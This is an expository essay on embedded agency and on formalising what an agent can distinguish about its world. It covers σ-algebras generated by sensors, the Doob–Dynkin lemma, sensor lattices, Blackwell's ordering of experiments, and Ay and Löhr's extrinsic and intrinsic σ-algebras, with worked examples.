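# Embedded agency and what an agent can distinguish about its own world

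## Agents that are part of the world they model

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. "Agent" here means anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. All of these are embedded, but most mathematical theories of learning and choice describe an agent that stands outside its world and receives data from it. This difference matters when we ask which states of the world an agent can tell apart. If the agent is outside the world, the answer follows from a description of its sensors. But an embedded agent's sensors and memory are part of the states it is trying to tell apart, so it is less clear what a correct answer would look like.

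The question of what an agent can distinguish about a world it is part of comes from work on embedded agency. Measure theory, the branch of mathematics underlying probability, provides the σ-algebra (read "sigma-algebra"), which can record the yes-or-no distinctions the agent is able to make.

### The player and the game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems, introduces the subject through two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game is running, but he knows what each sequence of presses would do in each one. He never has to think about himself, because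 he is not in the game and nothing in it can change how he thinks.

Alexei's situation fits the Cartesian model, in which agent and world are separate and connected only by fixed input and output channels. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct but interact. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, likens the input channel to a slit in an otherwise complete wall, with a second slit for the agent's motor signals. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, class it as a Cartesian dualist because nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions from past data.

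The survey's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function to feed inputs into, because her own choice is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways agents like her differ from Alexei. Such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

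Soares gives an example in which the missing channels matter. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one prize, or it may crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent's thinking therefore affects the outcome through a channel that is neither an observation nor an action. A modeller who foresaw this could add heat to the list of outputs, but that would fix the model only for this box. A physical computer also draws current, makes noise and wears out, and any of these could matter in another case.

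### A model inside the thing it models

Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties into four groups. The group on world-models concerns what an agent can represent and tell apart. An agent larger than its environment can store an exact model of it, think through every course of action and, where it is uncertain, store every way the environment might be. An embedded agent has to keep its model in a memory that is a small part of the world the model describes. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), the first version of this part of the survey, says that an agent can't fit inside its own head. If the model covered every detail of the world, it would cover every detail of the agent, including the model, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent.

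The difficulty remains even if the agent is restricted to modest hypotheses, as Soares shows. Suppose a predictor's only hypotheses are computer programs that are shorter than some length l and run for at most t steps between observations. The predictor has to run these programs to make its predictions, so it needs more than t steps per observation. Any world that contains the predictor must also run for more than t steps per observation. No such world is among its hypotheses, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

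Demski and Garrabrant point out that the argument from size has a limit, because a short description can specify a very large world. A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only roughly. The argument shows only that an embedded agent cannot have the explicit, fully computed model that Alexei has. It does not show that the agent must be wrong or ignorant about the laws of its world, and it leaves open which facts about the current state the agent can determine.

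Even with more memory, an embedded agent would face a further difficulty, because its model has to include the agent itself, and the agent acts on what the model contains. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and deliberately build a road that doesn't match it. No map of that road can be accurate, however large, because the road depends on the map. Most worlds are less hostile, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a milder form of the problem arises whenever several agents predict one another, because an accurate model of another agent has to include that agent's beliefs about the modeller.

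Their remedy is to let the agent hold beliefs about a "universe" made up of its own policy and its environment, so that it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a world model may describe: how observations depend on actions, how actions depend on observations, and the joint process that agent and environment produce together, which has no outside input. The choice affects which states a model must distinguish. In the paper's example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin toss, the other holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. If any sequence of actions is possible, arbitrarily long holds produce infinitely many states of belief about the bit, and a predictive model must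 distinguish them all. If the environment is coupled to a simple controller that never holds more than twice before resetting, the model needs only finitely many.

Both proposals place the agent inside the model, unlike Alexei, but still give it a fixed list of observations and actions, like his screen and controller. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts instead with the environment, a universal computer that simulates the agent as one of its computations, though it too describes what the agent can do by its inputs and outputs. Pace and Noosphere89's encyclopedia entry *Embedded Agency*, which shares its title with the survey, describes the whole programme as not fully formalised.

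### States, events and distinctions

The vocabulary for telling states apart is older and quite precise. A world state is a complete description of how things are in a given model. For a die, the states are the numbers 1 to 6. An event is a set of world states, and it occurs when the actual state is in the set. For example, "the number is even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. A partition divides the states into non-overlapping classes that together include every state.

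Suppose now that an agent sees the die through a blurred camera and can tell only which of the classes {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} the number is in. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2016) defines a distinction as a set of world states such that knowing the class of the actual state is always enough to decide whether that state is in the set. "The number is at most four" is a distinction for this agent because each class lies entirely inside or outside {1, 2, 3, 4}. "The number is even" is not, because every class contains one even and one odd number. The distinctions are exactly the unions of classes, so three classes give 2³ = 8 distinctions, including the empty set, out of 2⁶ = 64 events.

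Such a collection obeys three closure rules, and any collection of sets that obeys them is a σ-algebra:

1. The empty set is in the collection.
2. If a set is in the collection, so is its complement, i.e. the set of all states outside it.
3. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are in the collection, so is their union, even when the list is infinite.

The second rule holds because an agent that can settle a yes-or-no question can also settle its negation. The third holds because an agent that can settle each question on a list can also settle whether the answer to at least one of them is yes. Intersections follow from these two rules, since "both A and B" is the negation of "not A or not B". The rules describe what the agent's information settles, and Ay and Löhr caution that they do not imply that some part of the agent carries out the reasoning.

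The partition and the σ-algebra carry the same information if there are finitely many classes, but with infinitely many, different σ-algebras can produce the same partition. For example, one σ-algebra on the points of a line consists of all countable sets and their complements, and another consists of all sets of points. Both include each single point as a distinction, so both put every point in its own class. But only the second contains the distinction "the point lies to the right of zero". Ay and Löhr therefore work with sets of distinctions rather than partitions.

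Roboticists usually describe what a sensor can distinguish with a sensor map, a function h that assigns a reading h(x) to each state x of the world. (For a noisy sensor, h assigns a probability distribution over readings instead.) *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) gives the example of a proximity sensor that returns TRUE if it is within five centimetres of a wall and FALSE otherwise. The preimage of a reading is the set of all states that produce it, so the preimage of TRUE is the set of states in which the sensor is that close to a wall. Without noise, each state has exactly one reading, so the preimages partition the set of states. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) also describes this partition.

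Given a σ-algebra on the states and another on the readings, a function from states to readings is measurable if the preimage of every set in the σ-algebra on readings belongs to the σ-algebra on states. Every question one may ask about the reading is then also a question about the world that the σ-algebra on states includes. The sensor-generated σ-algebra is the smallest σ-algebra on the world states that makes the sensor map measurable. If there are finitely many readings and each can be identified separately, it consists of all unions of the preimages of individual readings, as with the blurred camera.

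### A lamp and its sensor

An agent with a perfect light sensor observes a lamp, and the world has two states, on and off. The sensor gives 1 for on and 0 for off. The σ-algebra generated by the sensor has four members: the empty set, {on}, {off} and {on, off}. "The lamp is on" is the event {on}, which belongs to this σ-algebra, so the agent can tell whether the lamp is on.

The sensor, however, is a physical object and can break. Suppose that the world state includes the sensor's condition and that a broken sensor always gives 0.

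| World state | Reading | Is the lamp on? |
|---|---|---|
| on, working | 1 | yes |
| on, broken | 0 | yes |
| off, working | 0 | no |
| off, broken | 0 | no |

The preimage of 1 is the single state (on, working), and the preimage of 0 consists of the other three. The σ-algebra again has four members: the empty set, these two preimages and the set of all four states. "The lamp is on" is now the event {(on, working), (on, broken)}, which is not in the σ-algebra. The agent can therefore no longer always tell whether the lamp is on, even though the hardware has not changed and the sensor may be working.

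An agent that knows the sensor map can still tell from a reading of 1 that the lamp is on. But a reading of 0 could mean either that the lamp is off or that it is on and the sensor is broken. Since a distinction has to be settled in every state, the agent can't distinguish whether the lamp is on, though it may still be nearly certain. Suppose the lamp is on half the time and the sensor is broken one time in a hundred, independently of the lamp. The probability that the lamp is on, given a reading of 0, is then 0.005 / 0.505, or about one per cent, which is low enough for most purposes. But the agent can calculate this only if its model includes the possibility of a broken sensor. In the two-state model, which leaves that possibility out, the probability is zero.

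What an agent can distinguish depends on which set of states is used to model its world. Assuming that the sensor works removes the two broken states from the four-state model. This leaves the two-state model, in which the agent can again tell whether the lamp is on. Both models are mathematically valid, and the readings alone don't determine which one to use. *Virtual Reality for Robots* makes a similar choice explicitly, in a footnote about the display that feeds the robot's sensors. The display is part of the physical world, but the set of states stands for "the rest of the world". For an embedded agent, it is not obvious what to leave out of the states, since the wiring behind the sensor can fail as well.

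A sensor's σ-algebra describes what someone who already knows the sensor map could determine from the reading. In the example, somebody who could see both the lamp and the sensor wrote the table, but the agent receives only a 0 or a 1. If the sensor's wires were crossed, so that it gave 0 for on and 1 for off, it would generate the same σ-algebra on the two lamp states as the correct sensor, and "the lamp is on" would still be in it. But an agent that does not know which of the two sensors it has cannot tell from either reading whether the lamp is on. If the world state includes the wiring, the sensor's σ-algebra no longer contains "the lamp is on", because a reading of 1 may mean a lit lamp with correct wiring or a dark lamp with crossed wiring.

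In the four-state model, the agent also cannot tell from the reading whether its own sensor is working, which is the event {(on, working), (off, working)}. If it acquires a flawless self-test that reports the sensor's condition, the classes become {(on, working)}, {(off, working)} and {(on, broken), (off, broken)}. The agent can now tell whether its sensor works, but when the sensor is broken it still cannot tell whether the lamp is on. The self-test is also a component that can fail. Including its condition in the model doubles the number of states to eight and raises the same question of whether the agent can tell that the self-test is working.

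## What a sensor lets an agent tell apart

Most sensors give the same reading in many different states. A thermometer that shows whole degrees reads 20 at both 20.1 and 20.4 degrees, so an agent that has only this reading cannot tell the two temperatures apart. The sensor-generated σ-algebra represents exactly the yes-or-no questions about the world that an agent can answer from the reading. Constructing it requires knowing the sensor map, which specifies the reading each state produces, and is easiest when the sensor has finitely many readings and no noise.

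### From readings to distinctions

*Formalization of information* (Lee, 2017) gives the example of Bob, who is in a room with a door that is either red or blue. He can see the colour when the light is on, but not in the dark. The world has four states, since the door may be either colour and the light may be on or off. Bob's eyesight is a sensor with three readings: "red", "blue" and "dark". The σ-algebra follows from these readings in three steps.

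1. Find the preimage of each reading. The preimage of "red" is the single state (red, on), the preimage of "blue" is (blue, on), and the preimage of "dark" consists of (red, off) and (blue, off).
2. Treat the three preimages as the classes, or cells, of a partition.
3. Form every union of cells. Each cell is either in the union or out of it, so n cells give 2ⁿ distinctions. Bob's three cells give eight, out of the sixteen sets of states.

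"The light is on" is one of the eight distinctions, because it is the union of the "red" and "blue" cells. "The door is red" is not, because it contains only half of the "dark" cell. No smaller σ-algebra makes the sensor map measurable, because any that does must contain the three preimages and therefore all their unions. The number of distinctions grows quickly with the number of readings. A thermometer that shows whole degrees from 0 to 100 has 101 cells and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ distinctions.

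The cells are also the atoms of this σ-algebra, i.e. the largest sets of states that no distinction separates.

As with the lamp, Bob sometimes knows more than the list suggests. When the light is on and the door is red, he knows that it is red. Lee writes K(E) for the set of states in which an agent knows that E has occurred, which are the states whose whole cell lies inside E. For Bob, K(red) contains only (red, on), and K(blue) contains only (blue, on). Lee calls E an "informed event" if K(E) and K(not E) together include every state, so that in any state the agent knows whether E has occurred. "The door is red" is not an informed event for Bob, because neither K(red) nor K(blue) includes the two dark states. The informed events of a finite partition are exactly its distinctions.

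### Quantities that depend only on the reading

The Doob–Dynkin lemma characterizes the quantities, such as a distance or a price, that an agent's sensor determines. Let h be a sensor map and let f be a function that assigns a real number to each state. Then f is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by h if and only if there is a measurable function g on the readings with f(x) = g(h(x)) for every state x. In other words, the σ-algebra determines the quantity f exactly when the agent could calculate it from the reading alone.

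The proof is short when there are finitely many readings. If f is measurable, then for each number c the set of states where f equals c is a distinction, so it is a union of cells. So f has a single value on each cell, and g can assign that value to the cell's reading. Conversely, if f(x) = g(h(x)), then f can't vary within a cell, because the reading doesn't. For infinitely many readings, the usual proof starts with functions that take only the values 0 and 1, extends the result to finite sums of them, and then takes limits.

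The lemma also limits what an agent can do. An action that depends only on the current reading has to be the same throughout each cell. Bob can follow the rule "open the door if the light is on", but not "open the door if it is red and leave it shut if it is blue", because in the dark the second rule requires different actions in two states that look the same to him.

### Comparing one sensor with another

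The same reasoning lets us compare sensors. In *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation*, a sensor h₁ can simulate a sensor h₂ if h₂(x) = g(h₁(x)) for some function g, so the reading of h₁ is enough to calculate the reading of h₂. This holds exactly when the partition of h₁ refines the partition of h₂, meaning that every cell of h₁ lies inside a cell of h₂. If the two partitions are the same, the sensors are equivalent, even if their hardware is very different.

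One of the paper's sensors is a rod that measures how far an obstacle has pushed it in. It reads zero both in open space and when its tip only just touches a wall. A contact switch at the tip separates these cases and so refines the partition. Another sensor is a contact strip with N equal segments, which reports the segments that are touching something. A strip with more segments does not always refine one with fewer. A strip with four segments can simulate one with two, but a strip with three cannot. If the strips have length 1, the two-segment strip can distinguish a contact at 0.4 from one at 0.6, which the three-segment strip cannot do because both fall in the same third. The three-segment strip can distinguish 0.1 from 0.4, which fall in the same half, so neither strip refines the other.

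*Sensor Lattices* (LaValle, 2019) arranges all possible sensor models for a given world into a hierarchy of this kind. The null sensor is at the bottom. *11.1.1 Sensors*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, defines it as a sensor that gives the reading 0 in every state, so its partition has one cell and it cannot tell any states apart. Sensors that give a different reading in every state are at the top. A world with three states has five partitions: one that separates all three, three that merge a single pair, and one that merges everything. The three in the middle are not comparable with one another.

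In a lattice, any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For two sensors, the upper bound is the sensor that reports both readings, and the lower bound is the sensor that answers only the questions each could answer alone. Suppose four rooms stand in a row. One sensor shows whether the robot is in the left pair or the right pair, and another shows whether the floor is light (rooms 1 and 3) or dark (rooms 2 and 4). Each sensor has four distinctions. Both lists include the empty set and the set of all rooms, so pooling them gives six. But a robot with both readings can identify its room, which gives sixteen distinctions. One of the new ones is "the robot is in room 1 or room 4", which neither reading settles alone.

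Noiseless sensors with finitely many readings are ordered the same way whether we compare their partitions, their σ-algebras or their ability to simulate each other. If one sensor's partition is finer than another's, its σ-algebra is larger and it can simulate the other sensor.

### Agents that remember

An agent with a memory can combine readings from different times. For example, a clock cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order and chimes only in state 1. The agent hears a chime or silence at each step, and it wants to know which state the clock started in.

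The first reading divides the starting states into {1} and {2, 3, 4}, which gives four distinctions. At the second step the clock chimes only if it started in state 4, so an agent that remembers both readings can divide the states into the cells {1}, {4} and {2, 3}, which gives eight distinctions. After the third step it has all sixteen. An agent without memory has only its latest reading, which always separates one starting state from the other three. It therefore always has four distinctions, but a different set of four at each step.

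The first t readings together generate a σ-algebra, ℱₜ. If the agent forgets nothing, each ℱₜ is contained in the next, and this growing sequence is called a filtration. By the Doob–Dynkin lemma, what the agent does at step t must be a function of its first t readings. The agent can therefore follow the rule "leave when the clock first chimes" but not the rule "leave one step before the clock first chimes". To follow the second rule when the clock starts in state 4, the agent would have to leave at the first step, but it hears the same silence then as it would if the clock had started in state 2 or 3.

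The clock's starting state determines everything that follows, but the starting state of a world that changes at random does not, so the usual approach is to treat each complete history of such a world as one state. The filtration then consists of distinctions between histories, and it may include many distinctions about the past and few about the present. For example, if someone tosses a coin again each time an agent looks at it, the agent can know every earlier result without knowing which side is up now.

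LaValle's chapter *11. Sensors and Information Spaces* includes the initial conditions and the agent's past actions in the history, along with its observations. Actions can help the agent tell more apart by changing what the sensor measures. A filtration assumes perfect recall, which a fixed-size physical memory cannot provide for long.

### Noise

A noisy sensor can give different readings in the same state, so its readings no longer divide the states into separate cells. Its sensor map is a Markov kernel β, and β(x, B) is the probability that the reading falls in the set B when the state is x. The σ-algebra generated by β is the smallest one that makes the function x ↦ β(x, B) measurable for every B. Two states belong to the same atom of this σ-algebra if and only if they give the same probability distribution of readings.

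Suppose the world consists of one bit, and a sensor reports it correctly with probability p. If p is 0.99, the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.99 when the bit is 1 and with probability 0.01 when it is 0. These distributions differ, so the σ-algebra separates the two states and contains all four subsets of the state space. If p is 0.51, the σ-algebra is the same, because the probabilities, now 0.51 and 0.49, still differ. It doesn't reflect that an agent starting with even odds will be 99 per cent sure of the bit after one reading from the first sensor but only 51 per cent sure after one from the second. The distributions coincide only at p = 0.5, where the σ-algebra contains just the empty set and the whole space.

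Calling these sets "distinctions" also stretches the word, because one reading from either sensor leaves the answer open. The σ-algebra describes what the agent could determine from an unlimited number of independent readings of a state that never changes. The fraction of readings equal to 1 would then approach its true probability, so the agent would eventually detect any difference in probability.

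A difference between two states may take many readings to detect. Suppose a sensor reads 1 at a rate of 0.50 in one state and 0.51 in the other, and the agent wants at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either state. The natural test compares the observed fraction of 1s with the midpoint, 0.505. With n readings, the fraction has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. A normal distribution exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time, so the agent needs 1.645 × 0.5/√n to be at most 0.005, which gives n ≈ 27,000. A sensor that reports a bit correctly 51 per cent of the time has rates of 0.49 and 0.51, which are twice as far apart, so about 6,800 readings are enough. If the sensor is correct 99 per cent of the time, one reading is enough. The number of readings needed grows without limit as the gap between the rates shrinks, but the σ-algebra changes only when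 the gap is exactly zero.

Another way to handle noise is to make it part of the state. *Cognitive limits and preferences for information*, a paper in decision theory, describes combining the original states with a set of noise states and representing the noisy sensor as a partition of the combinations. For the one-bit sensor, the noise is either "true", meaning the reading equals the bit, or "flipped". This gives the same kind of four-state model as the lamp whose sensor may have crossed wires. The sensor is noiseless on the larger set, but "the bit is 1" is no longer a distinction it can make, even at 99 per cent accuracy.

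The kernel's σ-algebra shows that the agent can tell what the bit is in the long run, while the partition of the four states in the larger model shows that it can't tell from one reading. Neither σ-algebra depends on whether the accuracy is 51 or 99 per cent, since in the larger model the accuracy appears only in the probability of "flipped".

### Blackwell's ordering

Comparing the accuracy of noisy sensors requires the probabilities of their readings in each state. The statistician David Blackwell developed the standard comparison in the early 1950s. He called a kernel from states to readings an experiment. Experiment A is at least as informative as experiment B if B can be reproduced by randomly altering A's reading, without looking at the state again. For example, reversing the 99 per cent sensor's reading with probability 0.48/0.98, or about 49 per cent of the time, reproduces the 51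 per cent sensor. The 99 per cent sensor can't be reproduced from the 51 per cent sensor, whose chance of reading 1 is only 0.02 higher when the bit is 1 than when it is 0. Random alteration can't widen that gap to the better sensor's 0.98.

Blackwell proved that A is at least as informative as B by this definition exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their prior probabilities and payoffs, can expect to do at least as well with A as with B. One direction is easy, since a person with A can always produce B's reading and then act as they would have acted with B. The harder direction shows that if A cannot reproduce B, B is better for some decision.

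Many pairs of experiments are not comparable, because which one is better depends on what is at stake. Suppose a machine part is equally likely to be cracked or sound. Test A detects half of all cracks and never gives a false alarm. Test B is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the part is cracked. If a missed crack and a false alarm each carry a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.25 with A and 0.30 with B, so A is better. If the loss from a missed crack rises to 2, the expected loss is 0.50 with A and 0.45 with B, so B is better. Both tests generate the same σ-algebra, in which "the part is cracked" is a distinction.

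Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022), in *Information Hierarchies*, explain that if A is more informative than B in Blackwell's ordering, one can always model the noise so that A's signal refines B's, meaning that whoever receives A's signal also knows B's. In the one-bit case, A's signal would consist of the 99 per cent reading and the result of the random reversal, from which B's reading follows. Two separate devices with independent noise could have the same accuracies, but the owner of the better device would not know what the worse one displays. Brooks and colleagues also show that for some collections of more than two experiments, no way of modelling the noise makes every more informative signal a refinement of every less informative one, so a better-informed agent may be unable to know everything that a less well-informed agent knows.

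### Covers

For a robot that must never make a mistake, probabilities may matter less than which states a reading rules out. For this purpose, *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) represents a noisy sensor as a cover, a collection of sets that together include every state but may overlap. Each set is the preimage of one possible reading, meaning all the states that could produce it, so the set's size shows how many states that reading leaves open. The sets overlap because noise can make the same state produce different readings.

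Their example is a robot in a world with three positions. Its satellite positioning sensor gives either the correct position or one that is off by one. If the only possible readings are 1, 2 and 3, then reading 1 leaves positions 1 and 2 open, reading 3 leaves 2 and 3 open, and reading 2 rules out nothing. If the possible readings at each position are equally likely, the three positions have different distributions of readings, so the kernel generates all eight sets, as a perfect sensor would. The two sensors have different covers, however, because the cover of a perfect sensor is {1}, {2} and {3}.

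Covers have the opposite weakness. They leave out how likely each reading is, so every one-bit sensor that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has the same cover, as the table below shows.

| Accuracy | Distinctions in the σ-algebra | Sets in the cover | Readings for at most 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | {0, 1} | no number is enough |
| 51% | 4 | {0, 1} | about 6,800 |
| 99% | 4 | {0, 1} | 1 |
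| 100% | 4 | {0} and {1} | 1 |

Blackwell's ordering ranks all four sensors, with each strictly more informative than the one above it in the table.

Zhang and Shell order covers by what a robot can be certain of achieving. If the goal lies to the left at one junction and to the right at another, and the same reading is possible at both, no action is safe on that reading. Removing some of a sensor's possible readings, while leaving at least one for every state, never hurts, because a plan that works for every reading still works for those that remain. Adding a more precise reading doesn't help in the worst case, since the sensor may still give the vague one. So a sensor that always reports {1, 2} can guarantee the same goals as one that occasionally reports {1} instead. If one ignores such additional readings, LaValle's ordering of partitions is a special case. But the additional readings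 matter when a task forbids the robot to learn something, such as that it is at position 1, because the occasional precise reading would reveal it.

### Infinitely many states

In infinite worlds, where several σ-algebras can share one partition, which of two agents has more information can also depend on whether we compare their partitions or their σ-algebras. The standard example comes from Patrick Billingsley's probability textbook, and Lee discusses it at length. The state is a random number between 0 and 1, with equal probability for intervals of equal length. The finest partition puts each number in its own cell. The smallest σ-algebra that contains these cells is again the one made up of countable sets and their complements, so it lacks the event "the number is below one half". A coarser partition with just two cells, the numbers below one half and the rest, generates a σ-algebra that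 does contain this event.

Dubra and Echenique (2004), in *Information is not about measurability*, turn this into a paradox about decisions. An agent bets on whether the number is below one half and wins 1 if it guesses correctly. With the two-cell partition it always wins. With the finest partition it knows the exact number, so it should also always win. But if its guess has to be measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the single points, the set of numbers for which it guesses "below" must be countable or have a countable complement. The agent then makes the same guess with probability 1 and has expected winnings of one half, so a decision-maker in this model would prefer less information to more. Dubra and Echenique conclude that a σ-algebra does not adequately describe what a signal tells its recipient.

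The σ-algebra that a sensor generates depends on both the sensor map and which sets of readings the agent can recognise, so both have to be specified. A sensor that reports the exact number has [0, 1] as its set of readings. The usual σ-algebra on this set is the Borel σ-algebra, the smallest one that contains all intervals. It contains the set of readings below one half, so the preimage of that set belongs to the sensor-generated σ-algebra, and the agent wins the bet. The paradox arises only if one builds the σ-algebra from the individual cells and discards the structure of the readings.

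Blackwell's theorem about atoms, which is separate from his theorem about experiments, gives a condition under which the problem cannot occur. Ay and Löhr state it for Souslin spaces, a broad class that includes the real line and all finite-dimensional spaces. If a σ-algebra of Borel sets on such a space is countably generated, meaning it is the smallest σ-algebra containing some countable list of sets, then it consists of exactly those Borel sets that are unions of its atoms. The partition into atoms therefore determines the σ-algebra, as in a finite world, so a Borel measurable quantity is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra if and only if it is constant on each atom.

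A sensor with real-valued readings always meets the condition, because the preimages of intervals with rational endpoints form a suitable list. The σ-algebra of countable sets and their complements does not meet it. If a countable list generated this σ-algebra, we could make every set on the list countable by replacing each uncountable set with its complement. Together the sets would then contain only countably many points. No set on the list would separate the remaining points from one another, so they would all lie in one atom. This is a contradiction, because each single point is an atom of this σ-algebra.

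The economists Carlos Hervés-Beloso and Paulo Monteiro offered a different reply in 2013, which Lee examines. They call a set "informed" if every cell of the partition lies entirely inside or outside it, so uncountable unions of cells also count. A finer partition then always has a larger σ-algebra of informed sets, and the σ-algebra of the finest partition includes the set "below one half". To go from a σ-algebra back to a partition, they take its atoms if it is countably generated. If it is not, they first replace it with a countably generated one that differs only by sets of probability zero.

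Lee has two objections. The first is that, for the finest partition, every set of numbers is informed, including sets too irregular to have a well-defined probability, and an expected payoff that depends on such a set is undefined. Admitting only Borel sets easily fixes this. The second, deeper objection is that the method for going back from informed sets to a partition depends on probabilities, although informed sets themselves do not. In Billingsley's example, the agent starts out knowing the exact number, but every set in the σ-algebra of countable sets and their complements has probability 0 or 1, so the method returns the partition with a single cell, which represents an agent that knows nothing.

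Lee separates knowledge, which cannot be false, from belief, which here means assigning probability 1. For knowledge, he shows that partitions and σ-algebras are interchangeable if the σ-algebra is countably generated and the partition's informed events form such a σ-algebra. Some partitions fail this condition. One example uses a circle of circumference 1 and a rotation by an irrational distance, with two points in the same cell if repeated rotation carries one to the other. There are uncountably many cells, each of them countable, but every Borel set that is a union of cells has probability 0 or 1. No measurable sensor with real-valued readings can therefore have these cells as its preimages. Its reading would be the same with probability 1, so one cell would have probability 1, but every countable set has probability 0.

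For belief, Lee claims that the two descriptions are always interchangeable once we add to the σ-algebra every event that has conditional probability 0 or 1 in each state. This is supposed to restore all the Borel sets in Billingsley's example. The argument has a gap here, because it requires "proper" conditional probabilities, which give probability 1 to every event in the σ-algebra that contains the actual state, and none exist in this example. Each single point x is an event in the σ-algebra, so a proper conditional probability at x must give x probability 1. The conditional probability of "below one half" would then be 1 for numbers below one half and 0 for the rest. But a conditional probability must also be measurable with respect to the σ-algebra, and this function is not, because "below one half" is not in the σ-algebra. *Cognitive limits and preferences for information* mentions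 as a known difficulty that proper conditional probabilities may not exist.

That paper represents what the decision-maker observes with a partition and the events they can process with a separate σ-algebra. It finds that a person who understands only events with probability zero or one, such as countable sets and their complements, gains nothing from any source of information. Under this interpretation, the agent in the bet receives the exact number but cannot process whether it is below one half, so it should be expected to win only half the time.

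## What acting over time adds to what an agent can tell apart

States that give the same reading now may give different readings later, especially if the agent acts. Bob could not see the colour of the door in the dark, but if he can reach a light switch, he can turn on the light and look. The σ-algebra that a sensor generates depends only on the present reading, so a definition for an agent that acts over time must also include the distinctions it could make from later readings. Ay and Löhr construct two σ-algebras that do this, which differ in how they treat some states that no sequence of readings can separate.

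### The sensorimotor loop

In the first half of the twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it exists for one animal, which consists of the aspects of its surroundings that affect it and that it can affect. One of his illustrations shows a bee's surroundings as a person sees them, next to the few aspects the bee perceives. Uexküll described an animal and its surroundings as a "function-circle", in which the animal responds to certain stimuli and its responses change the stimuli that follow. Researchers in robotics and cognitive science now call this the sensorimotor loop.

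Ay and Löhr describe the loop with four Markov kernels. A mechanism without randomness is a special case.

| Kernel | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| β, the sensor | world state | reading |
| φ, the agent's internal dynamics | previous memory and new reading | new memory |
| π, the policy | memory | action |
| α, the world's dynamics | action and world state | next world state |

At each step, the world produces a sensor reading, the agent updates its memory and chooses an action, and the world moves to its next state. The world affects the memory only through the sensor, and the memory affects the world only through the agent's actions.

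### The extrinsic σ-algebra

The extrinsic σ-algebra is the smallest σ-algebra that contains the sensor's distinctions and is closed under the world's dynamics. "Closed" means that, for every action a and every set B in the σ-algebra, the probability that a takes the world into B is a function of the current state that is measurable with respect to that σ-algebra. One can build it in rounds.

1. Start with the σ-algebra that β generates.
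2. For each action a, each distinction B obtained so far and each number r, add the set of states from which a leads into B with probability greater than r. Then add whatever the closure rules require.
3. Repeat the second step indefinitely, and take the smallest σ-algebra that contains the result of every round.

In the example of the clock that chimes only in state 1, the only action is to wait. The sensor separates {1} from {2, 3, 4}. Only state 4 leads into {1}, so the first round adds {4}. Only state 3 leads into {4}, so the second round adds {3}, and the σ-algebra now contains all sixteen sets of states. Each round corresponds to one more chime or silence the agent could wait for.

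This construction treats each action separately. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a steering wheel, we may also want the probability of moving into B to be measurable as a function of the action and the state together, which Ay and Löhr call joint measurability. Using Blackwell's theorem on atoms, they prove that the extrinsic σ-algebra has this property whenever it is countably generated. It is always countably generated if there are only countably many actions, as in any digital controller. For uncountably many actions, they leave open whether a smallest jointly measurable σ-algebra exists. The usual method of intersecting all the candidates may fail here, because joint measurability concerns sets of action–state pairs, and such a set can be measurable for each of two candidates without being measurable for their intersection.

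Agents without memory have a partial substitute. Combining the policy and the world's dynamics gives one kernel, which takes a state to an action and a next state, and this kernel always has a smallest σ-algebra. However, this σ-algebra reflects the dynamics only for actions that the current policy takes, so it may have to change if the agent changes its policy.

### The intrinsic σ-algebra

The intrinsic σ-algebra depends only on what reaches the sensor. For each starting state and each infinite sequence of actions, carried out in order regardless of the agent's usual policy, α and β determine a probability distribution over infinite sequences of readings. Two states are equivalent if they give the same distribution under every sequence of actions. The intrinsic σ-algebra is the smallest one that makes all these distributions measurable functions of the starting state, and its atoms are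 the classes of equivalent states.

If Bob can switch on the light, the states (red, off) and (blue, off) are not equivalent, because pressing the switch leads to different readings. "The door is red" is therefore in his intrinsic σ-algebra. For Bob and for the clock, the extrinsic σ-algebra contains the same sets as the intrinsic one. Ay and Löhr give an example with five states in which the two σ-algebras differ. The agent in their example only watches, and its sensor reads 0 or 1.

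| State | Probability of reading 0 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | ½ | 4 |
| 5 | ½ | 5 |

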